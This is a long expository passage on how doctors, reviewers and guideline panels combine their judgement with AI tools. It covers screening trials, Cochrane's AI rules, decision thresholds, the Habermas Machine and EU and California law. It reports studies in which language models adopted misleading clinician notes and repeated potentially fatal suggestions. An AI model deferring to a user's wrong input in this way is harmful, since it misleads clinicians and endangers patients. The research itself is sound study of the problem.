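The best evidence from real patients comes from mammography. In Sweden and several other countries, two radiologists normally read each set of images. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

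An analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that could just about be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, a 29 per cent increase, with no significant rise in false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign that the women benefited, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm.

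Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, from two readings per woman to an average of about 1.1, so extra reading does not explain the additional cancers found.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last screening found nothing. The rate of these cancers is a better test than the number found at screening, because it includes cancers that the readers missed. It was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but the trial's design could show only that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

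MASAI does not show how much of the benefit came from splitting the cases, because the software also gave radiologists decision support while they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't establish synergy. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the trial is good evidence for giving low-risk images one reader instead of two, but not for leaving them without a reader.

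The weak point is that only scans the AI scores as highest risk get a second reader. In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half the interval cancers would therefore have had a single reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 94 per cent and left the second unchanged. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, but improving the software's detection of cancers that radiologists already find adds little protection against the ones they miss.

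#### Using disagreement to decide what needs another look

ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, kept both radiologists and added the AI as an independent third reader, whose results the radiologists did not see. Doctors met to discuss any examination whose AI risk score passed a set limit, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. This arrangement saves no reading time, but it can catch a cancer that both radiologists missed if the doctors take the AI's warning seriously.

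*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested replacing one of two human readers with an AI to screen photographs of the back of the eye. An arbitrator settled disagreements. Using the AI greatly reduced the amount of human reading, and accuracy stayed comparable in some settings.

In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, doctor and program disagreed on 20, and the program was right on 14 of those. An arbitrator therefore has to be right on at least 15 of the 20 to beat the program alone. The arbitrator never sees the six cases where doctor and program made the same mistake. A hospital would have to check a random sample of the cases where the two agreed to estimate how many such mistakes there are.

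### Who gives an opinion first

Disagreement between a person and a machine is informative only if each answers without seeing the other's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders in which doctors and GPT-4 could work, with 70 American doctors taking part. They used the same written cases and scoring as the GPT-4 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, but instructed their version of GPT-4 to act as a collaborator.

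In the machine-first group, doctors read the program's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the doctor-first group, they wrote their answers and pasted them into the program with the case, and could then revise them after seeing its response. The program also compared the two opinions, listing points for and against each diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
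| Doctors before seeing the program's answer | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the program's answer first | 85% |
| Program alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the program's score as 90 per cent, but on either figure its lead over the doctors it helped could be due to chance. The three-point gap between the two orders (interval −1.7 to 7.6) could also be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The machine-first group did 8.9 points better (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

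Both groups gained more than the two points that doctors gained from ordinary GPT-4 in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, but the doctors' greater experience with generative AI may also explain the difference. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint of their trial, reports that 8 per cent of its doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier one. The 75 per cent baseline came from the doctor-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. A group using ordinary GPT-4 would have helped to separate these explanations.

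#### The machine's drift towards the doctor

The transcripts showed that when the doctor answered first, the doctor's opinion partly shaped the program's analysis, even though the researchers had told the program to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them, but only 3 per cent of the time when it had not.

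The researchers tested for this pattern only after noticing it, and the sample was small, but a larger study confirms it for newer models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model was given a case alone, then with either an expert's notes that included the right diagnosis or misleading notes that left it out.

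The expert's notes made the models 20.4 points more likely to list the right diagnosis, but that gain is hard to interpret because a model could achieve it by copying the expert's list. The misleading notes made the models 5.4 points less likely to list the right diagnosis. This drop can't be dismissed as copying, because the models were given the same case and had often found the answer without help.

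Losses varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and more reasoning made no consistent difference.

The misleading notes also contained bad suggestions for what to do next. Doctors had rated these suggestions by how much harm they could cause, and GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of those that could lead to death. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 11 per cent.

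Lopez and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to run each case 20 times and keep only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32 to 5 per cent on average, but it could also discard a good suggestion that a model makes only occasionally. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. For the three models tested, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes.

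A doctor who treats the program's agreement as confirmation may be counting their own opinion twice. To prevent this, a hospital could run the program before adding the doctor's view to the case, and show its answer only after the doctor has written theirs. The two opinions would still not be fully independent if the notes named a suspected diagnosis, as a referral letter often does.

In the Stanford study, either the doctor or the program had always seen the other's answer, so the researchers did not test two fully independent opinions. The doctors who saw the program's answer first may have done well simply because it was usually right. If the program had often been wrong, the same readiness to follow it would have lowered their scores, as seems to have happened in the trial in Pakistan.

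### Evidence in place of a recommendation

If doctors follow or dismiss a program's recommendations too readily, the program could stop making them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own hypotheses. The program may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend one. The person chooses an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over another.

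If the doctor with the stroke patient asked about prescribing the drug, the program would list the favourable trial and the hospital registry as reasons to prescribe it, and the trial that showed no benefit, the bleeding in both trials and the patient's two falls as reasons not to. The doctor would still have to weigh them.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. The weight of a finding is the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so findings that count against the hypothesis have negative weights. A positive result in the Danish infection experiment doubled the odds of infection, so its weight was +0.69, and a negative result cut them to a third, so its weight was −1.10. Adding the weights gives the overall effect if the findings are independent.

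In one set of experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, though this came with a small increase in under-reliance, where people reject correct advice.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reported the opposite result. Evidence for and against did not improve decisions, and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants read it only superficially, although the design was meant to encourage careful weighing. The results may differ because of the tasks or how each program presented its evidence, and Miller co-authored the favourable test. Because the results conflict, a hospital has little reason to replace recommendations everywhere. It could try the method on the cases that a deferral rule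 sends to doctors, where extra time is easier to justify.

A list of evidence can also mislead even if it recommends nothing. Three papers from one trial may look like three points in favour, and the registry may look as strong as a randomised trial. Language models tended to treat irrelevant facts as significant on script concordance tests, so a model that must fill both sides of a list may invent a weak objection to a good option. The program should group papers by trial, show how certain each item is, and be allowed to leave one side empty.

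### Dividing a review by stage

Systematic reviewers already work in separate steps, so it is natural to give some steps to a machine and keep others for people. Flemyng (2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews. They allow authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. The authors remain responsible for the findings and for the decision to use AI, and they must keep the AI under human oversight.

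Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This covers choosing studies, appraising their risk of bias, extracting data, combining results and rating certainty. They generally need not report AI that only corrects spelling or grammar.

The organisations base their position on the RAISE recommendations ("Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis"). Cochrane's March 2026 guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories.

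| Category | What reviewers must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Check the output before using it, usually by reading all of it |
| Validation within the review required | Measure the tool's performance on this review and show that it is good enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Treat the output as a starting point, or as an addition to the usual methods |
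| Not acceptable | Do not rely on the output |

The category depends on both the task and the tool. A program that counts keywords to help design a search is acceptable, but a language model that drafts the review's protocol needs human verification. AI agents that search for papers are acceptable for getting a sense of a subject but not for the formal search. That limit is sensible, given how many articles such tools missed in the Spanish plume test.

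Flemyng is stricter about language models in *Right tool, right job*. She writes that reviewers must either verify the output of every such tool or validate the tool within their review. This seems to include the search agents that the guidance calls acceptable. She also lists reasons to reject a tool, such as a lack of published validation in a relevant setting or performance claims based only on the developer's own studies.

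#### Cochrane's test of two tools

Cochrane is testing whether AI tools meet its standards in real reviews. It chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and plans to try them in about 15 review updates. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* sets out how researchers will compare AI tools with people working alone at screening titles and abstracts, screening full articles, and extracting data. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study. Cochrane expects results in the latter part of 2026.

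Under Cochrane's rules, a screening tool is dropped if it finds fewer than 80 per cent of the relevant studies, or if the top of its 95% interval is below 95 per cent. A tool that found 170 of 200 relevant studies (85 per cent) would pass the first test but fail the second, because its interval would end at about 90 per cent. For extraction, the minimum is 92 per cent, and major errors must not exceed 3 per cent. Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on such thresholds, so these are a starting point.

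The study covers steps that models have already performed fairly well and whose results people can check. It will not show whether a tool can appraise a trial, decide whether two trials should be averaged together, or rate the certainty of the result. The doctor with two conflicting trials depends most on those judgements.

Even so, a mistake at an early stage can decide the outcome. If a screening tool misses the trial that found no benefit from the stroke drug, reviewers will see one favourable trial and no conflict, however careful they are. A tool that finds 95 per cent of relevant studies would miss at least one of two key trials in about one review in ten, if its misses are independent.

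Using the machine as a second screener is safer. Flemyng and her co-authors cite an estimate that a person who screens abstracts alone has a 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If the machine had the same risk, and a study were excluded only when both rejected it, they would lose less than 2 per cent of relevant studies. The figure would be higher if they tend to overlook the same studies. People would also have more irrelevant articles to read, because either screener could keep an article in.

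#### Disagreement over how to appraise a study

Appraisal is harder to hand over to a machine because reviewers often disagree about it. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether disagreement between people and models could reveal which questions on an appraisal checklist are unclear.

Five language models applied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated. The questions covered how well a paper reports a type of statistical study in which researchers follow people over time and group them by how they change. Average agreement with the experts ranged from about 10 per cent on one question to nearly 100 per cent on others.

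One troublesome question asked whether a paper included information about the distribution of its variables. The models often answered yes if they found a few basic descriptive statistics, while the experts wanted evidence that the statistical assumptions had been tested. The researchers rewrote the question with examples of what would count. They split other questions in two and removed four, including the one with the lowest agreement.

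On the revised checklist, GPT-5 mini's agreement with the experts rose from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.73, and the other four models also improved. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because removing questions that cause disagreement raises average agreement even if the remaining questions are no clearer. The researchers also reused the experts' old ratings of these papers for the new questions instead of collecting new ones. Although GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more often on single questions, its ranking of the papers by total score matched theirs less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.63 to 0.41.

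Van der Kuil and colleagues suggest leaving the clear questions to models and the ambiguous ones to people. Rankings based only on questions with high agreement matched the experts' rankings fairly well, with correlations from about 0.58 to 0.93, while those based on questions with low agreement sometimes bore no relation to the experts' rankings.

Disagreement can arise even when a question is well worded. Another item asked whether a paper gave the size of each group "for all models tested". The language models often found the sizes for one statistical model and answered yes without checking the rest. The wording is clear, so the fault seems to lie in the checking. Splitting the question made it easier for the language models, but a reviewer who rewrote every question they got wrong could end up with a checklist that suits the machine and holds studies to a lower standard. Having two experts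 answer each question separately would help show whether the wording or the model is at fault. If the experts also disagree with each other, the question probably needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the model, a person should continue to answer that question.

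## Decisions that turn on values as well as evidence

A test of accuracy can't show whether a person or a machine should make a choice that depends on the patient's values, because such a choice has no single right answer. In an article that NDTV republished, Andrew Parsons, who teaches medicine at the University of Virginia, gives the example of Marcus and Tomás, two 68-year-olds with slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and affect sexual function, or have regular tests and biopsies and treat the tumour only if it grows. Parsons cites a study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of the cancer within 15 years with either approach, though it was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring.

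Marcus cannot bear to leave his cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás saw radiation leave a friend diminished, and he is relieved to choose monitoring. He also has advanced heart failure, which threatens his life more than the tumour does, so the two men differ in their medical facts as well as their priorities. But even if Tomás had a healthy heart, both choices would be reasonable. A test that accepted only "treat" would mark his choice wrong because of what he cares about. A scoring guide could credit either choice, as the GPT-4 trial on management decisions credited any reasonable point, but the score would then not show which choice suited the patient.

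### The threshold for acting

Suppose a patient has a probability p of a harm that treatment would prevent. Treating a patient who was never going to suffer the harm is a false alarm, and failing to treat one who was is a miss. Each has a cost, measured against having made the right choice. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not treating is p × C(miss). Treating is better when the second is larger, which is when

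p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, for someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad, and 50 per cent for someone who thinks they are equally bad. If the probability is 30 per cent, the first person should act and the second should not, although they agree about the risk. The formula applies the rule of choosing the action with the greatest expected value, which Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

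The threshold also shows that judging decisions by accuracy involves a value judgement. If 100 patients each have a 30 per cent chance of the harm, treating none of them is the right decision for 70, and treating all of them is right for only 30. But if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, treating none is the worse choice, because 30 misses are as bad as 120 false alarms and treating all produces only 70. A hospital that picks the program with the most correct answers has assumed that both errors are equally bad, perhaps without anyone having decided this.

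Some disagreements about the evidence do not affect the decision. If the doctor puts the risk at 30 per cent and the program puts it at 45, a patient whose threshold for treatment is 20 per cent should accept it whichever estimate is right, and a patient whose threshold is 50 per cent should decline it. The difference between the estimates matters only if the patient's threshold lies between them.

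The patient also doesn't have to put an exact number on their values. If the stroke drug prevents two strokes and causes three serious bleeds per 100 patients, it is worth taking for anyone who thinks a stroke is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed. Most people could say whether they think so more easily than they could name a ratio.

### Whether the evidence is strong enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into producing a probability as well as into the patient's comparison of it with a threshold. If he is right, a machine that produces the probability does not leave all the value judgments to the patient.

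Rudner wrote that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, though evidence never proves one completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Choosing the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance also means deciding how much risk of a mistake to accept.

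This became known as the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended it to choices that researchers make well before they reach their conclusions. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* also describes this weighing of errors as part of "the very formulation of the evidence". Systematic reviewers face such a choice when a trial report is unclear, because they risk trusting a bad result if they give the report the benefit of the doubt and discounting a good one if they do not.

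Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the vet or the doctor. The scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

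Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 30 per cent is the right figure, which again requires a decision that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view faced great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, it would be hard to put into practice, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

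A program that tells the doctor "the drug reduces strokes" is accepting a hypothesis, as Rudner's scientist does. In the earlier example of two trials with opposite results, it might give this verdict because the fixed-effect interval just excludes zero. The doctor would not learn how close the result was, and patients who fear bleeding would get the same verdict as patients who fear strokes. On Jeffrey's view, the program should instead report that the drug cuts the odds of a stroke by about 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 25 per cent.

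That range still depends on a judgement, because a random-effects average of the same two trials would give a much wider range. Rudner is therefore right that reporting numbers does not remove every value judgement. But the program can show both ranges and the assumption behind each, and the patient can then decide how to weigh strokes against bleeds, which is the judgement that matters most to them.

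Ranges are also harder to use than verdicts. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and a busy doctor may just act on the middle of the range. Jeffrey mentioned another solution, in which the scientist decides separately for each use of the hypothesis. A program could do that with little effort by asking the patient how bad each outcome would be and basing its verdict on the answer.

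### The evidence-to-decision framework

Panels that write medical guidelines decide for thousands of patients at once, so they can't consult each one. Many use evidence-to-decision frameworks, which are part of the GRADE system for rating certainty. These separate questions that a panel might otherwise answer together. *Ideometrics* traces the frameworks to the DECIDE project, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The table applies the criteria in *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* to the hypothetical stroke drug.

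| Criterion | Question | What the panel might discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | How large are the benefits and harms? | Two strokes prevented and three serious bleeds per 100 patients |
| Certainty | How certain is the evidence of those effects? | Two trials that disagree |
| Values | Do people differ much in how they value the main outcomes? | Some patients dread a stroke far more than a bleed, and others don't |
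| Balance | Do the effects favour the drug, given their certainty and people's values? | Whether most patients would call a stroke more than 1.5 times as bad as a bleed |
| Costs | How much does the drug cost, and is it cost-effective? | The price of the drug and of treating bleeds, less the savings from fewer strokes |
| Equity | How would it affect health equity? | Whether patients who live far from a hospital could get a bleed treated in time |
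| Acceptability and feasibility | Would the people concerned accept it, and could services provide it? | Whether clinics have time to monitor patients for bleeding |

The full list also covers whether the problem is a priority and how certain the evidence on costs is. Panels choose from set answers. In *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for dietary guidelines, the answers about the size of an effect range from "trivial" to "large", and panels can also choose "varies" or "don't know".

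Because the questions are separate, high-certainty evidence doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation, nor is it always required for one. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, allowed a strong recommendation for a test on moderate-certainty evidence if the test was feasible and acceptable and its benefits clearly outweighed its harms.

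In the World Health Organization's process, a technical team fills in the evidence under each criterion, and the guideline panel then makes the judgements and the recommendation, as *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines* describes. A machine could take over some of the technical team's work without changing the panel's role. For example, it could search for studies of how patients value strokes and bleeds, as it does for trials of the drug.

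The separation between facts and values is not complete. Somebody has to choose which outcomes to list, and a panel that counts strokes and bleeds but leaves out tiredness has made a value judgement before it looks at any evidence. The "balance" question also recombines facts and values, and a panel can still answer it by instinct. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks*, a review of frameworks for environmental health, reports that guideline developers use the phrase "values and preferences" with unclear and variable meaning. The phrase could mean how bad a patient thinks a stroke would be, or a dislike of taking tablets. A program told to consider "values and preferences" would face the same ambiguity, so a hospital should specify which outcomes patients are to compare.

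### The Habermas Machine

A panel must reach one recommendation even if its members have different values. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine could help groups do this on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

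Groups usually had five members, who wrote their opinions in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members ranked those too.

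The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, an extra person acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

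People's own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. It did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

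The researchers compared the wording of the machine's statements with the wording of members' opinions to measure how much weight minority opinions received. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement. That weight rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. Even so, people's positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

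The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that, after three weekly sessions, opinion had shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine issues. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, for example, while views on Brexit did not change.

#### What the agreement means

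The comparison with human mediators is weaker than it looks because the mediators, though given some training and promised a bonus, were not professionals and could not revise their statements after hearing criticism. Groups also seemed to converge when the human's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator who consults people privately. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it drafts a statement in seconds.

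Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the design itself. Participants write and vote alone and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for the statement that best satisfies them, whereas democratic deliberation should also let people work out what their preferences ought to be. He adds that a system built to produce agreement cannot conclude that two positions are irreconcilable. That last point seems too strong. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, says that a statement of common ground can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

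*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions what the high rankings show. They would look the same whether members had reasoned their way to a shared view or the machine had found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The shift in members' own positions is some evidence against the second explanation, but it was small. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was.

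For decisions with conflicting evidence, the most serious limit is that the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that a drug is harmless, it may draft a false statement that all five endorse. The citizens' assembly also left out the stage where members would normally hear from experts. A guideline panel that used such a system would have to settle the evidence first and use the machine only for what remained in dispute.

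#### Later tests of summaries and simulated groups

A public body might ask a language model to summarise people's opinions instead of holding a vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented people who said it did less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives. They also represented opinions less well if software had identified the content as unusual. The gap almost vanished when the researchers split the opinions at random.

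These gaps are small, and the scores came from a trained model that agreed only moderately with human raters. But the gaps are in the opposite direction to Tessler and colleagues' result, in which minority views gained weight after the criticisms. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, though one plausible reason for the difference is that people in the minority could see the Habermas Machine's first statement and object to it.

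Other researchers have tried replacing the participants as well. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, so that they don't have to keep reading, writing and returning as a discussion develops. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people that had discussed a logic puzzle, gave each person's initial answer to an AI agent, and let the agents discuss the puzzle. The agents reached full agreement more often than the people had. Agents that reasoned at length agreed almost every time, mostly on a wrong answer. The size of the error may not carry over to disputes about values, which, unlike the puzzle, may have no correct answer, but agreement among simulated people is still poor evidence that the real people would agree.

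### Letting a machine apply people's values

The best argument for using a machine in such decisions is that it can apply values consistently once people have stated them. Doctors may be as inconsistent in weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed as the psychologists Goldberg studied were in their diagnoses. A doctor who saw a patient bleed to death last week might steer the next patient away from the drug. A program could ask every patient the same questions and treat the same answers alike.

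The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States shows how a decision that depends on values as well as evidence can be made for a whole population. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes an older system that prioritized patients by time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life. People complained that it was unfair to older patients and ignored urgency. After public consultations, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables. People argued about the weights, and the algorithm now applies them to every patient. The process took 20 years, and the essay suggests that AI mediation could make such consultations faster.

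This works less well when people form their preferences while making the choice. At a risk of 30 per cent, a patient should accept treatment if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient says "four times" on Monday and "twice" on Thursday, a program that recorded only Monday's answer would wrongly recommend treatment. The program could reduce the problem by telling patients the threshold and asking again when their answers are close to it. But some patients find out what they care about only by talking to a person who knows them, or to someone who has had the treatment.

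Combining people's values can also override a minority's. Suppose seven patients think a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and three think a miss is four times as bad. The average ratio is 1.9, which gives a treatment threshold of about 34 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, a program that used the average would recommend treatment for nobody, although three of the ten should have it by their own standards. A hospital can avoid this by using each patient's own threshold. It can't do this when deciding whether to buy a scanner, because one decision covers all patients.

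For shared decisions like that, choosing a rule for combining preferences is itself a value judgement. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could give everyone equal weight or consider only the person who disagreed most. Tessler and others present this flexibility as an advantage, because anyone can see the rule and change it. They also warn that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, in which case those people would not have equal influence even if everyone's preferences were weighted equally.

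The authority to choose the rule belongs to the people who must live with the result, or to someone they have appointed. Technical skill does not give that authority to the system's designers. Likewise, even if a program could predict from Tomás's records that he would choose monitoring, his doctor should still ask him, because the decision is his and the prediction might be wrong.

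## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the 74-year-old patient takes the stroke-prevention drug on the program's recommendation and has a serious bleed. The family asks who is accountable. They could be asking who must explain to them why the drug was prescribed, or who is legally liable and could have to pay compensation or lose a licence. They could also be asking who has the authority to stop the drug, or to correct the program before it advises the next patient.

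One person can hold any of these without the others. The table describes a hypothetical hospital where the program's prescriptions go ahead unless a doctor vetoes them, and the doctor has one minute to review each.

| Who | Gives the family reasons | Bears legal liability | Can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints officer | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor with the veto | Yes, if the doctor knows them | Yes | In principle, but one minute is rarely enough |
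| Manager who chose the program's settings | Rarely | Seldom in person | Yes, for every later patient |
| Company that built the program | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, by updating it |

The doctor is most exposed to a lawsuit, yet the manager and the company have more control over what happens to patients. A complaints officer who reads out a language model's explanation may also be giving the family reasons that played no part in the recommendation.

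### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the result. An organisation can use health data for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

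Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. To prevent this, guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 state that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA explained only in outline how it had calculated the score, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did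 not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and the rule on automated decisions would not cover SCHUFA.

A human signature therefore does not always take a decision outside Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Courts may treat medicine differently from credit, but a hospital can at least count how often its doctors accept a program's recommendations. The radiologists in the knee study usually kept their own answer when the machine disagreed, so it rarely decided for them. A hospital whose doctors accept 99 recommendations in 100 looks more like the lender, although its doctors may have checked every case and agreed.

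The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

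These duties concern what overseers are able to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the machine's errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite being trained to evaluate it.

Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, credit, public benefits and emergency triage. It does not cover systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, a group that in the Act's original text includes much medical software. A patient whom a program ranked low in an emergency department could therefore ask for an explanation, but the family of the stroke patient probably could not.

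Most of this does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

### California's ban on dismissal by machine alone

California passed a narrower law in September 2026, on discipline and dismissal at work. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the system's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

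The employer must give the employee a written notice that explains the system's role and includes contact details for someone who can say more. The employee can also ask for a description of the data the system used. If someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. The civil penalty of $500 per violation won't deter a large company much, but a court can also award damages.

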